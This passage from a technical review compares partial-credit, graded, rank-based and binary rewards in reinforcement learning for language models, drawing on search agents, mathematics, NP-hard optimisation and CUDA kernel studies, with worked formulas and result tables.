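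An example from Wang and colleagues shows that the score can reveal little about an agent's reasoning. The question asks who directed a romantic comedy starring Ludacris and an actor from the television series *7th Heaven*. Two agents correctly answered Garry Marshall, who directed *New Year's Eve*. The actor in both the film and the series is Jessica Biel, but neither agent identified her. The first had a P of 0.072 and wrongly claimed that Halle Berry was in *7th Heaven*. The second had a P of 0.111 and relied on Barret Swatek, who was in the series, but none of the quoted passages place her in the film. Both agents reasoned badly, but only the first agent's P falls below the threshold, and Wang and colleagues present the second as a success.

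The exact threshold made little difference between 0.05 and 0.2. On the MuSiQue benchmark, F1 was 53.5 with a threshold of 0.05, 54.3 with 0.1 and 53.8 with 0.2. It fell to 51.9 with a threshold of 0.3, but 88% of rollouts then counted as having poor evidence and received the teacher's corrections. Using the teacher too often could explain the drop, since applying it to every rollout also lowered F1.

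## Does partial credit help or hinder the learning of fully correct answers?

C-GRPO and SRPO learn nothing from a question when every attempt fails, and neither does ordinary GRPO with a binary reward. If the model solves a task with probability p and makes G attempts, the chance that all the rewards are equal is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

as *VeriGate* (2026) notes. The first term is the chance that every attempt succeeds, and the second is the chance that every attempt fails. With p = 1%, a group of eight produces no update 92% of the time.

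Partial credit can give these groups a signal, but it can also draw the model toward answers that are only partly correct. There is good evidence for both effects.

### Long tasks and rare successes

Successes quickly become rarer as tasks get longer. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task with n subproblems, each of which the model solves with probability s once it has solved the prerequisites. With a binary reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of the update (the size of its useful part relative to its random variation) is proportional to $s^{n/2}$. With credit for the share of subproblems solved, the ratio is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ under some further conditions. If s is 0.8, going from 10 subproblems to 40 divides the ratio by about 28 with the binary reward, but only by 2 with partial credit.

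Their own reward counts how many results from a reference solution the model reaches. A correct final answer earns the full count, even if the model took another route. They prove that this reward has the same best policies as a binary one if some policy always reaches the answer. The proof doesn't cover a model that can succeed only some of the time. Such a model can still earn more on average by settling for partial progress, as with the reward in *TEV*.

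### Grading wrong solutions by their first error

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, grade wrong solutions to mathematics problems by how far they get before going wrong. A language model acts as the judge. It checks each step against a reference solution and finds the first error, so it doesn't have to solve the problem itself. The solution's score is the share of steps before that error. If the fourth of five steps contains the first error, the score is 3/5. The method, SGPO, turns this score into a reward:

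$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\text{score} - \gamma)}}$$

Chen and colleagues appear to use β = 10 and γ = 0.5, which turn scores of 1/5, 3/5 and 4/5 into rewards of 0.05, 0.73 and 0.95. A wrong solution can therefore earn almost as much as a correct one, which earns 1. But they use these grades only in groups where every attempt failed, so a wrong solution with partial credit is never compared with a correct one in the same group. They also stop using the grades after the first three of 12 passes through the training problems.

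They prove that partial credit speeds up learning in a very simple case where a solution has two steps. The model gets the first step right with probability p and, if it does, gets the second right with probability q. A wrong first step always leads to a wrong second step. The model makes two attempts at a time, and partial credit gives 0.5 for getting only the first step right.

The two rewards lead to different updates only when one attempt gets the first step right and the other gets nothing right. A binary reward gives both attempts 0, so nothing changes. With partial credit, the half-right attempt has an advantage of +1, and the update reinforces its correct first step along with its incorrect second step. On average, the log-odds of each correct step change as follows.

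| Step | Binary reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| First | p(1 − p)q | p(1 − p) |
| Second | pq(1 − q) | p²q(1 − q) |

With partial credit, the model learns the first step faster but the second step more slowly. Chen and colleagues prove that, starting from p = q = 0.5, a model trained with partial credit has a higher chance of solving the whole problem after every update than one trained with the binary reward. The difference is small at first. One update raises that chance from 25% to 29.0% with partial credit and to 28.2% with the binary reward.

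Under the same formulas, the binary reward can do better if the first step is already easy. Starting from p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, one update raises the chance of a full solution from 45% to 50.3% with the binary reward and to 50.0% with partial credit. Partial credit gains less from learning the first step faster, and its slower learning of the second step matters more.

In practice, SGPO produced modest gains. The table shows average scores on nine mathematics benchmarks.

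| Model | Before training | GRPO | SGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.9 | 63.7 | 64.9–66.2, depending on the judge |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.6 | 53.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 39.9 | 40.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.7 | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.8 | 79.2 | 80.2 |

These are the best-tuned results. When Chen and colleagues repeated SGPO four times on the 7-billion-parameter model with one of the judges, the runs averaged 64.9, lower than the best-tuned run's 65.4 but still 1.2 points above GRPO. The benefit also varied by benchmark. On AIME 2025, the same model scored 40.6% before training, 36.7% after GRPO and between 35.2% and 40.4% after SGPO.

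The evidence that SGPO helps with hard problems is somewhat stronger. Given 16 attempts at each of the 209 problems in five benchmarks, SGPO solved ten that GRPO didn't and missed one that GRPO solved. A separate experiment showed that models can learn from failed attempts. Chen and colleagues trained models only on groups where every attempt had failed, and accuracy on the AMC 2023 competition rose from 58.6% to 61.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 69.5% for the 32-billion-parameter one, though neither improved on the MATH500 benchmark.

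Many of the failed solutions were probably close to correct. Solutions in the main experiments were limited to 8,192 tokens, and the stronger distilled models used about 6,000 on average. Some solutions marked wrong were correct reasoning that ran out of space. A model that learns to produce these has little left to learn before it can produce complete ones. Chen and colleagues found that SGPO helped less when solutions went wrong early or had little structure, and it sometimes did worse than GRPO.

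### How a mediocre answer gets ahead

Partial credit is riskier when mediocre answers are common and the best answer is rare. In the earlier example of the slow and fast programs, the push on each output was its probability times its advantage. Shang and colleagues derive this push as the growth rate of the output's logit, the number that a language model converts into a probability:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,A(y)$$

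where π(y) is the output's probability and A(y) is its advantage. The difference between two outputs' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities.

Suppose the best, mediocre and bad answers start with probabilities of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.79 and get rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is 0.01 + 0.16 − 0.79 = −0.62, so the best answer has an advantage of 1.62 and the mediocre one 1.42. Multiplying each advantage by the answer's probability gives the first column of growth rates below. The last column shows the rates if the mediocre answer also gets −1, which lowers the average reward to −0.98.

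| Answer | Starting probability | Growth, mediocre answer gets 0.8 | Growth, mediocre answer gets −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 0.0162 | 0.0198 |
| Mediocre | 0.20 | 0.284 | −0.004 |
| Bad | 0.79 | −0.300 | −0.0158 |

When the mediocre answer starts out 20 times as likely as the best one, partial credit makes its logit grow about 17 times as fast, so its lead widens. Without partial credit, only the best answer's logit grows. A reward of −1 understates the mediocre answer's quality, since it is much better than a bad answer, but that reward helps the model find the best one.

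People sometimes favour partial credit because it increases the spread of rewards, which gives the algorithm more to learn from. Here, the variance of the reward starts at 0.54 with partial credit and 0.04 without it. But learning can still stall later. If the mediocre answer reaches a probability of 99% and the other two have 0.5% each, the mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of only 0.008 and the best answer's at 0.001.

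### How long the delay can last

The proof by Shang and colleagues that such a delay can be arbitrarily long depends on these assumptions:

- There is one prompt with a fixed list of outputs, and training on one output teaches the model nothing about the others.
- The algorithm uses exact gradients and very small steps, so there is no sampling noise.
- One output is best, one is mediocre with a positive reward, and the rest share a reward of zero or less.
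- The best output is rare at the start, and the combined probability of the bad outputs is between 5% and 10% of the mediocre output's reward.

The last assumption is restrictive. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the bad outputs must have a combined probability between 4% and 8%, and the full conditions also require the best output's initial probability to be below about one in a million. The mediocre output must therefore start with a probability of at least 92%, far higher than the 20% in the example above.

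In the proof, the mediocre output's logit grows so much faster than the best output's that the best output becomes even rarer. This continues until the mediocre output has almost all the probability and the updates nearly vanish, so training takes a long time to move away from it. If the mediocre output gets the same reward as the bad ones, its advantage is negative throughout training, and probability moves directly to the best output.

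If the best output starts with probability $\pi^*$, the time needed to approach the maximum reward with partial credit is at least a constant times $(\pi^*)^{-14/13}$. Without partial credit, it is at most another constant times $(\pi^*)^{-1}$. The ratio of the first bound to the second grows without limit as the best output becomes rarer, but it grows slowly. Making the best output a million times rarer increases the ratio by a factor of only 2.9. The real slowdown from partial credit may be much larger, because the first bound is a minimum and the second is a maximum.

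Simulations by Shang and colleagues suggest that stalling doesn't require such extreme conditions. The mediocre output started with a probability of 50% and the best one with 5%, 10% or 15%. The policy concentrated on the mediocre output first, and the delay in reaching the best one was longest when it started at 5%. When the mediocre output had a reward of −1, the policy moved straight to the best one. They saw similar patterns when they estimated the gradients from samples.

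### When training on one answer affects another

In a real language model, training on one answer changes the probabilities of others. A proof with one missing case probably shares most of its steps with the complete proof, so learning to write the incomplete proof should help the model write the complete one. But learning to write a program that prints a fixed answer probably does little to help the model learn the correct algorithm.

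Shang and colleagues model this with a similarity between outputs, which measures how much training on one output moves the logit of another. The best answer's logit then grows by its probability times its advantage, plus the mediocre answer's probability times its advantage, multiplied by the similarity between the two answers. The table applies this formula to the earlier example, assuming the bad answer is unrelated to the other two.

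| Similarity of mediocre and best answers | Best answer's growth, mediocre gets 0.8 | Best answer's growth, mediocre gets −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| −0.5 | −0.126 | 0.022 |

Partial credit makes the best answer's logit grow almost nine times as fast as it would without it when the similarity is 0.5, but lowers that logit when the similarity is −0.5. Shang and colleagues prove that negative similarity can lengthen the delay and, from some starting points, prevent the policy from ever favouring the best output. If the similarity is high enough, then under certain conditions a policy trained with partial credit reaches the best output, while one trained without it never does.

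### Which ranking errors matter

If a low reward for a mediocre answer can help, some of a reward model's ranking errors must matter less than others. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever the worse of two answers gets the higher reward. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that ignores the error when the worse answer's reward is below the policy's average reward, because training will usually make that answer less likely.

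They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared how well ordinary accuracy and harm-aware accuracy predicted improvement. Harm-aware accuracy was usually the better predictor, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. One reward model with an ordinary accuracy of 83% improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but made the 1-billion-parameter version much worse, even though the reward model's harm-aware accuracy for the smaller model was 85%.

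### Learning one constraint out of two

Shang and colleagues also tested partial credit on a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, using writing instructions that a program can check. All prompts in a dataset shared the same two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb and beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, while the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

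When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easier one. With the binary reward, the model learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B and OLMo-2-1B showed the same pattern.

The group sizes help explain why the binary reward could work at all. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 96 responses to each prompt. In one possible group, 48 responses meet neither constraint, 47 meet only the easy one and one meets both.

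| Response | Number | Advantage with partial credit | Advantage with binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets neither | 48 | −0.98 | −0.10 |
| Meets only the easy constraint | 47 | +0.94 | −0.10 |
| Meets both | 1 | +2.86 | +9.75 |

With partial credit, the 47 half-right responses account for 94% of the total positive advantage. With the binary reward, the one full success accounts for all the positive advantage, and its advantage is more than three times as large as with partial credit. A baseline above 0.5, as in CoRPO, would also stop the update from reinforcing the half-right responses.

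Once every response meets the easy constraint, the only possible rewards are 0.5 and 1. GRPO treats these exactly like 0 and 1, so partial credit is then no worse than a binary reward. The harm therefore probably happens earlier, while the model is learning the easy constraint, because responses that meet the hard one may become too rare to sample.

A difference in difficulty doesn't always cause stalling. Shang and colleagues found two other pairs of constraints where one was much easier at the start, yet the model learned both quickly with partial credit. One pair required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other required a verb at the start and the multiples of 7 between 10 and 50. With the binary reward, the model learned both constraints in one pair and neither in the other. The pair described above also required starting with a verb, so the result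 can depend on the other constraint in the pair.

### When partial successes lead to full ones

A binary reward works only if some attempts fully succeed. If 1% of attempts succeed, a group of eight, the size Chen and colleagues used, has an 8% chance of containing a success, while a group of 96 has a 62% chance. The same model on the same task could therefore need partial credit with small groups but not with large ones.

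In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation to test how often a model must succeed at first in order to learn. Qwen2-7B started with a success rate of about 3.5% and learned the quotation from a binary reward, after making no progress for 40 steps. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it from that reward. The researchers also found that a reward for closeness to the target, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to reach it, can teach behaviour that a model almost never produces at first. This reward suits the task because each correct edit brings the output nearer to the full quotation.

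Partial credit may help only at the beginning of training. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles that require writing programs in an unfamiliar language. Before training, the model solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Binary | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Progress stops after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test |
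| Share of tests passed, then binary | Under 1% of programs pass every test for about 450 steps after the switch, then nearly all do |

With partial credit, the model learned to occasionally write a fully correct program. The binary reward could then reinforce those programs without also rewarding partly correct ones. SGPO similarly stops grading wrong solutions a quarter of the way through training.

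This approach fails if improving on the partial measure doesn't lead to full solutions. On a harder family of puzzles, Sun and colleagues found that the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, but the model never passed every test. They also tried training on easier puzzles first. Pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for the target puzzles, which also involve finding patterns, but puzzles of similar difficulty about numerical values didn't.

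Partial credit can lead a model away from fully correct answers. In Sudoku, a grid can have many correct-looking entries and still be impossible to complete. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) reports that credit for partly correct grids reinforced attempts that satisfied local rules but failed to solve the whole puzzle. Programs can have the same problem. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) finds that passing more tests doesn't reliably mean a program is closer to being correct.

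Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, give another reason not to rely on partial credit. They trained models on a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. None of the methods they tried, including ones with denser rewards, produced a correct answer. Adding easier examples to the training data led to correct answers without any change to the algorithm, because the model could then learn from full successes instead of partial ones.

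A developer can check some of this before training by sampling several attempts at each task and counting the full and partial successes. If most tasks already have at least one full success and partial successes are far more common, the binary reward is the safer choice. If there are no full successes, partial credit or easier tasks are worth trying. Finding out whether learning the partial solution will make the full one more likely requires a short training run, with the rate of full successes tracked separately from the average reward.

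## How are models trained to find the best of many valid answers?

Counting full successes works only if a task has a point at which an answer is fully right, and many tasks have no such point. For example, any delivery route that visits each stop once is valid. A route with 20 stops has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and nobody may know which is shortest. Problems like this are often NP-hard, which means no known method finds the best answer quickly in every large case. However, checking that an answer is valid and measuring its quality usually take little time.

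To grade valid answers, a developer needs something to compare them with, such as the result of an ordinary solver or the model's other attempts.

### Comparing an answer with a solver's result

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ten NP-hard problems. One is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For each problem, a heuristic (a fast method that usually finds a good answer but not always the best) supplies a reference result. The reward is

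$$R = R_{\text{format}} + \begin{cases} \text{quality ratio} & \text{if the answer is valid} \\ -1.5 & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

where the format reward is 1 for correct formatting and −1 otherwise. For a tour, the quality ratio is the heuristic's length divided by the model's. For problems where a larger result is better, the division goes the other way. If the heuristic finds a tour of length 100 and the model's tour has length 125, the ratio is 0.8 and the total reward is 1.8. A correctly formatted tour that skips a city gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

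The penalty for invalid answers favors caution. Suppose the model can reliably produce a tour with a ratio of 0.5, or try for one with a ratio of 0.9 and risk an invalid answer. The safe tour gets a reward of 1.5 and a successful attempt gets 1.9, so the attempt has the higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than 83% of the time. If the reward were the ratio alone, with zero for an invalid answer, that threshold would be 0.5 / 0.9, or 56%.

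Li and colleagues' benchmark has 1,000 problems, generally larger than those in training. It reports the percentage of valid answers (the success rate) and the average quality ratio, which counts invalid answers as zero. The last column of the table below is the quality ratio divided by the success rate, which gives the average quality of the valid answers alone.

| Model | Success rate | Quality ratio | Quality when valid |
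|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 29.6% | 14.6% | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate a larger model's solutions | 56.8% | 43.0% | 0.76 |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 86.6% | 17.8% | 0.21 |
| Reinforcement learning, quality ratio | 93.1% | 46.6% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 36.2% | 0.58 |
| OpenAI o3 | 91.5% | 76.9% | 0.84 |

The abstract of *Forge* gives GPT-4o's scores as 29.6% and 14.6%, but in the results table those figures belong to the untrained Qwen model.

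Reinforcement learning improved the model mostly by making it produce valid answers more often. The average quality of a valid answer barely changed, although the untrained model may have answered only the easier problems. Imitation produced fewer valid answers but much better ones, perhaps because Li and colleagues kept only example solutions with a ratio above 0.5. Imitation also lowered the model's average score on five unrelated benchmarks from 50.4 to 38.4, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 53.6.

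Valid answers to the travelling salesman problem can still be poor. After training on that problem alone, the best model gave a valid tour every time, but its quality ratio was 29%. A tour with that ratio is about 3.4 times as long as the heuristic's. Li and colleagues describe a valid route three times longer than necessary as "functionally useless".

The same ratio can also mean different things on different problems. In one task, the model splits a network into halves while trying to cut as few connections as possible. GPT-4o, o3 and the trained model all gave valid answers at least 99% of the time, with quality ratios between 51% and 54%. A fairly arbitrary split may score about the same, so a ratio of 50% could be close to the minimum on this task but respectable on another.

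Li and colleagues found that quality-aware rewards gave a quality ratio of 46.6%, more than two and a half times the 17.8% from binary rewards. They report this improvement as "28.8%", which is the difference in percentage points. This result is the paper's best evidence for grading valid answers by quality, because the model trained with binary rewards produced valid answers nearly as often, but they were very poor.

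The binary-reward baseline in *Forge* may have been trained on different tasks from the model it is compared with. An earlier paper, *NP-Engine* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), describes a model trained only on the travelling salesman problem, without the heuristic's results. Its scores on four of the five unrelated benchmarks are identical to the baseline's. If the two are the same model, some of the 28.8 points may come from the change in training tasks. *NP-Engine* uses the same reward as *Forge* and reports the same 93.1% and 46.6%, so it isn't an independent replication.

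### When more valid answers make quality look worse

A model can also produce invalid answers by trying to get too close to the best one. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the answers of specialised solvers, using 500,000 examples of each problem. One was the orienteering problem, in which a route collects prizes at the places it visits but must not exceed a maximum length. Good solutions run close to the limit, and the model often went slightly over it.

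They then used GRPO with FOARL, which rewards both feasibility (whether the answer is valid) and optimality. An orienteering route gets 0.2 for readable output, 0.1 for starting in the right place, 0.2 for visiting no place twice and 0.5 for staying within the length limit. It also gets a score equal to its prize total divided by the best known total.

The formula appears to give the prize reward even to routes that exceed the length limit, but exceeding it still isn't worthwhile. For example, a route that breaks only the length limit and collects 110% of the best valid total gets 0.5 + 1.1 = 1.6, while the best valid route gets 2.

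| Problem | Feasible before | Feasible after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orienteering | 54% | 92% | 2.32% | 4.25% |
| Vehicle routing with limited capacity | 59% | 80% | 6.02% | 8.27% |
| Travelling salesman | 89% | 91% | 2.30% | 2.32% |
| Maximal independent set | 80% | 83% | 1.71% | 1.34% |

The gap is how much worse the model's answer is than the specialised solver's. It grew on the two problems where feasibility improved most. Jiang and colleagues average the gap over feasible answers only, and they favour the explanation that newly solved problems raised the average, rather than that the model traded quality for validity, because the share of answers within a given distance of the optimum didn't fall noticeably. If the 54% of orienteering problems that the model could already solve kept their gap of 2.32%, the newly solved ones would need an average gap of about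 7% to produce the new figure.

Scoring infeasible answers as zero, as *Forge* does, removes the apparent loss. Average quality then rises from 0.53 to 0.88 on orienteering and from about 0.56 to 0.74 on vehicle routing.

Because validity is easy to check, a user can also sample several answers and keep the best valid one. With eight samples, the trained model gave a valid answer to every orienteering problem, and the gap was 1.85%.

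### Ranking attempts against one another

A solver's result isn't always available, and a new problem may not have a good heuristic yet. *Reinforcement Learning Without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the model's attempts with one another. The researchers trained models to write programs for 12 tasks from AtCoder Heuristic Contests, which score each program on the quality of its approximate solutions. The model writes 16 programs for a task, and all of them run on the same ten hidden test instances.

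Lin and colleagues identify two problems with using a program's average score as the reward, which is the obvious choice. One is scale dominance, in which instances with large scores outweigh the rest. Suppose program A scores 9,000 on a large instance and 50 on each of nine small ones, while program B scores 10,000 on the large instance and 10 on each small one. B has the higher average, 1,009 against 945, although A scores five times as high on nine of the ten instances.

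The other problem is frequency dominance, in which many copies of a mediocre program outweigh one excellent program. Suppose a group of eight contains one program with a reward of 1, five near-copies of a common approach with 0.8 each, and two failures with 0. The average is 0.625. The best program has an advantage of 0.375 and each near-copy has 0.175, so the near-copies have a combined advantage of 0.875, more than twice that of the best program. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would rescale these advantages but leave their ratio unchanged.

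If each copy gets 0.3 instead, the average reward falls to 0.3125. The best program then has an advantage of 0.6875, and the copies have a combined advantage of −0.0625. In this group, training makes the copies less likely when each one's reward is below 1/3. When it is above 0.6, their combined advantage exceeds the best program's. This is a single-group example of the attraction to mediocre answers that Shang and colleagues analysed.

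Lin and colleagues' method, RiVER, replaces scores with ranks. Within each test instance, a program with rank r in a group of G gets

$$s = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it fails} \\ 1 & \text{if it is the sole winner} \\ \mathrm{clip}\left(\dfrac{G-1-r}{G-3},\,0,\,1\right) - 0.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where clip limits the fraction to the range from 0 to 1. Tied programs share the average of the ranks they occupy. RiVER averages s over the test instances and uses the result directly as the advantage, without subtracting a group mean.

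Ranking answers within each instance keeps instances with larger score scales from dominating, because a lead of 1,000 points on one instance counts no more than a lead of 40 on another. In the group of eight, the five copies occupy ranks 2 to 6, so they share the average rank of 4 and get 0.1 each. The table assumes that all the copies tie and the two failures are invalid.

| Programs | Total advantage, copies get 0.8 | Total advantage, copies get 0.3 | Total with RiVER |
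|---|---|---|---|
| One winner | +0.375 | +0.6875 | +1.0 |
| Five copies | +0.875 | −0.0625 | +0.5 |
| Two failures | −1.25 | −0.625 | −2.0 |

RiVER reduces frequency dominance but doesn't eliminate it. With the group size of 16 that Lin and colleagues used, seven copies ranked just below the winner have a combined advantage of 1.88, compared with the winner's 1. The imbalance would be much worse with raw rewards. If the winner got 1, each copy 0.8 and the other eight programs 0, the copies would have a combined advantage of 2.71, compared with the winner's 0.59.

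### Did ranking improve programming more generally?

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B with several rewards. They tested the models on ALE-Bench, which contains other AtCoder heuristic tasks, and on three pass-or-fail benchmarks (LiveCodeBench v5, LiveCodeBench v6 and USACO), where a program has to pass exact tests. The table shows the ALE-Bench rating and the average change, in percentage points, across the three pass-or-fail benchmarks.

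| Reward | Qwen3-8B, ALE rating | Qwen3-8B, pass-or-fail | GLM-Z1-9B, ALE rating | GLM-Z1-9B, pass-or-fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 845 | – | 805 | – |
| Average raw score | 903 | +0.2 | 886 | +1.9 |
| 1 for the highest raw average, 0 for the rest | 926 | −0.1 | 915 | +2.2 |
| Scores normalised within each instance | 935 | −0.4 | 929 | +1.9 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 960 | −0.1 | 931 | +1.1 |
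| RiVER | 987 | +2.4 | 962 | +3.5 |

Both parts of RiVER appear to improve ALE ratings. With evenly spaced ranks instead of raw scores, Qwen's rating was 57 points higher and GLM's was 45 points higher. The extra reward for the winner added another 27 and 31 points, respectively. Even with RiVER, both models ranked below about three-quarters of human participants.

For Qwen, RiVER improved LiveCodeBench v5 from 56.1% to 58.3%, v6 from 49.2% to 51.4%, and USACO from 40.4% to 43.3%. Lin and colleagues conclude that gains from training on raw scores don't transfer to pass-or-fail tasks. The Qwen results fit that conclusion, but on GLM, training on raw scores produced a gain more than half as large as RiVER's. Evenly spaced ranks transferred worse than raw scores on both models, so removing scale dominance isn't enough to explain the transfer. The reward for the winner seems to matter more, although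 Lin and colleagues appear to have trained each version only once, and differences of about a point could be due to chance.

In one example task, a program must join 300 moving points into ten groups of 30 while keeping the total distance between joined points small, with each distance measured at the moment of joining. Before training, Qwen's best program grouped the points by their order in the input list, regardless of where they were. The best program after raw-score training started from one point and added those nearest to it. The best program after RiVER training added whichever point was nearest to any member of the group so far, which makes the groups more compact and reduces the total distance.

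Both trained programs join all the points at the start, so neither takes advantage of points that drift closer together later. The winner of a group is only the best program the model wrote, so a better approach can be missing from the whole group.

### What ranks leave out

A winner gets the same reward whether it leads by 0.1% or 50%. Ignoring the margin makes sense when scores have no common scale, but it wastes information when the margin is reliable and matters to the user.

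RiVER's tie rule also shrinks the reward for the best program as the model learns to repeat it. Two programs that tie for first place share rank 1.5 and get a reward of 0.5 each. If all the programs in a group tie, each gets 0 and the group produces no update. This prevents a common solution from getting the full winner's reward every time it appears, but it also weakens the training signal for producing the best solution reliably.

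Average reward is a poor measure of progress when attempts are rewarded by rank. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that if each attempt's reward is the share of its rivals that it beats, the total reward in a group is constant. One attempt can gain only if another loses, so the average stays flat even if every program is getting better. A developer therefore has to track the original scores as well.

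A bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group might also reduce repeated mediocre answers, but GRPO weakens such bonuses. Suppose a group consists of two equally good programs, and each gets an extra 0.4 because they use different approaches. The group average also rises by 0.4, so their advantages stay at zero, as they would if the programs were identical. Gao and colleagues prove that a pairwise bonus like this has none of its intended weight in groups of two and only 3/7 of it in groups of eight.

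Team-GRPO, an alternative to GRPO, credits each attempt with the change it makes to the group's average reward. When quality and diversity were rewarded together on NoveltyBench, a test of open-ended writing, models trained with GRPO lost diversity in every run, while those trained with Team-GRPO kept it. The Team-GRPO paper didn't test the method on optimisation problems.

Ranks can also replace scores from a reward model, as in *GOPO* (2026). In one experiment with a 4-billion-parameter chat model, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward early, at step 175. Its answers from around that point won 52% of comparisons with GRPO's final ones, so GOPO trained the model faster but to a similar quality.

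### Rewarding fast code

Scale dominance can also occur between tasks. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to write kernels for Nvidia graphics processors. Some operations are much easier to speed up than others, so if the reward equals the speedup, the highest rewards go to easy operations. A kernel that runs an easy operation ten times as fast as the baseline gets 10, while one that runs a hard operation 20% faster gets 1.2.

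They replaced the speedup reward with one based on milestones. A kernel that fails the correctness check gets −1, and a correct one gets 1. The reward rises to 2 if the correct kernel takes at least about 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch code, and to 3 if it also beats torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimiser, by that margin. The table compares the two rewards on the 250 tasks of KernelBench.

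| Reward | Correct | Faster than torch.compile | Average speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25× |
| Milestones | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11× |

The third column favours the milestones almost by definition, since beating torch.compile is the top milestone. The last column is more surprising, because the milestones led to a much higher average speedup even though a kernel that is 6% faster than torch.compile gets the same reward of 3 as one that is ten times as fast. The average is a geometric mean, so a few huge speedups can't dominate it, and steady gains on hard tasks count for a lot. Dai and colleagues also measured the fastest kernel the agent wrote during each task, and the agent could keep improving its code after reaching the top milestone. They appear to have run each version once.

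Other developers keep rewarding larger speedups but compress the scale. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) uses a logarithm, apparently to base 2, and stops increasing the reward at a speedup of 16. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives 0.4 for code that compiles, another 1.0 for correct results, and a speed bonus of

$$\min\big(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\ 1.5\big)$$

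where s is the speedup. The table shows what each method gives for speed. The milestone column gives the total reward and assumes that ordinary PyTorch is no faster than torch.compile.

| Speedup | Raw | Logarithm | *AMDKernelVault* | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.007 | 3 |
| 2× | 2 | 1 | 0.375 | 3 |
| 4× | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 16× | 16 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |

Squaring the logarithm makes the bonus for small gains tiny, so a timing error of a few per cent hardly affects the reward. It also means that going from 2× to 4× adds three times as much to the bonus as going from 1× to 2×. The cap at 4× limits the effect of a faulty measurement, such as one that makes a kernel look 50 times as fast. In *AMDKernelVault*, typical speedups during training stayed well below the cap, and changing its value made little difference.

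## Do graded rewards beat binary ones when nothing else changes?

The milestone and raw-speedup rewards in *CUDA Agent* are both graded, so comparing them doesn't show whether a binary reward would have worked as well. Finding that out requires two training runs that differ only in whether the reward is binary or graded.

The closest comparisons come from search agents, where token F1 can replace exact match without any other change. Jayadas and colleagues made this swap, as did *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026). *R3S* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar change to a reward for translating mathematics problems.

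| Study | Task | Model, algorithm | Rewards (binary / graded) | Measure | Result (binary / graded) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayadas and colleagues | Questions needing search | Qwen3.5-0.8B, GRPO | Exact match / F1 | Exact match | Graded better with every seed | 3 each |
| Xu and colleagues | Questions needing search | Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | Exact match / F1 | Exact match | 42.2% / 39.1% | One score each |
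| Xu and colleagues | Questions needing search | Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | Exact match / F1 | Exact match | 29.7% / 28.8% | One score each |
| Kumar and colleagues | Search and calculation | Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | Exact match / F1 | Exact match | 48.0% / 48.2% | 3 / not given |
| Liu and colleagues | Translating mathematics problems | Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | Two levels / three levels | Accuracy on translated problems | 47.4% / 46.8% | One score each |

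Neither graded nor binary rewards are consistently better, and most of the differences are small. The judge ratings in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* and the partial credit in Shang and colleagues' two-constraint experiment beat binary rewards in only some settings.

### Exact match or F1 for search agents

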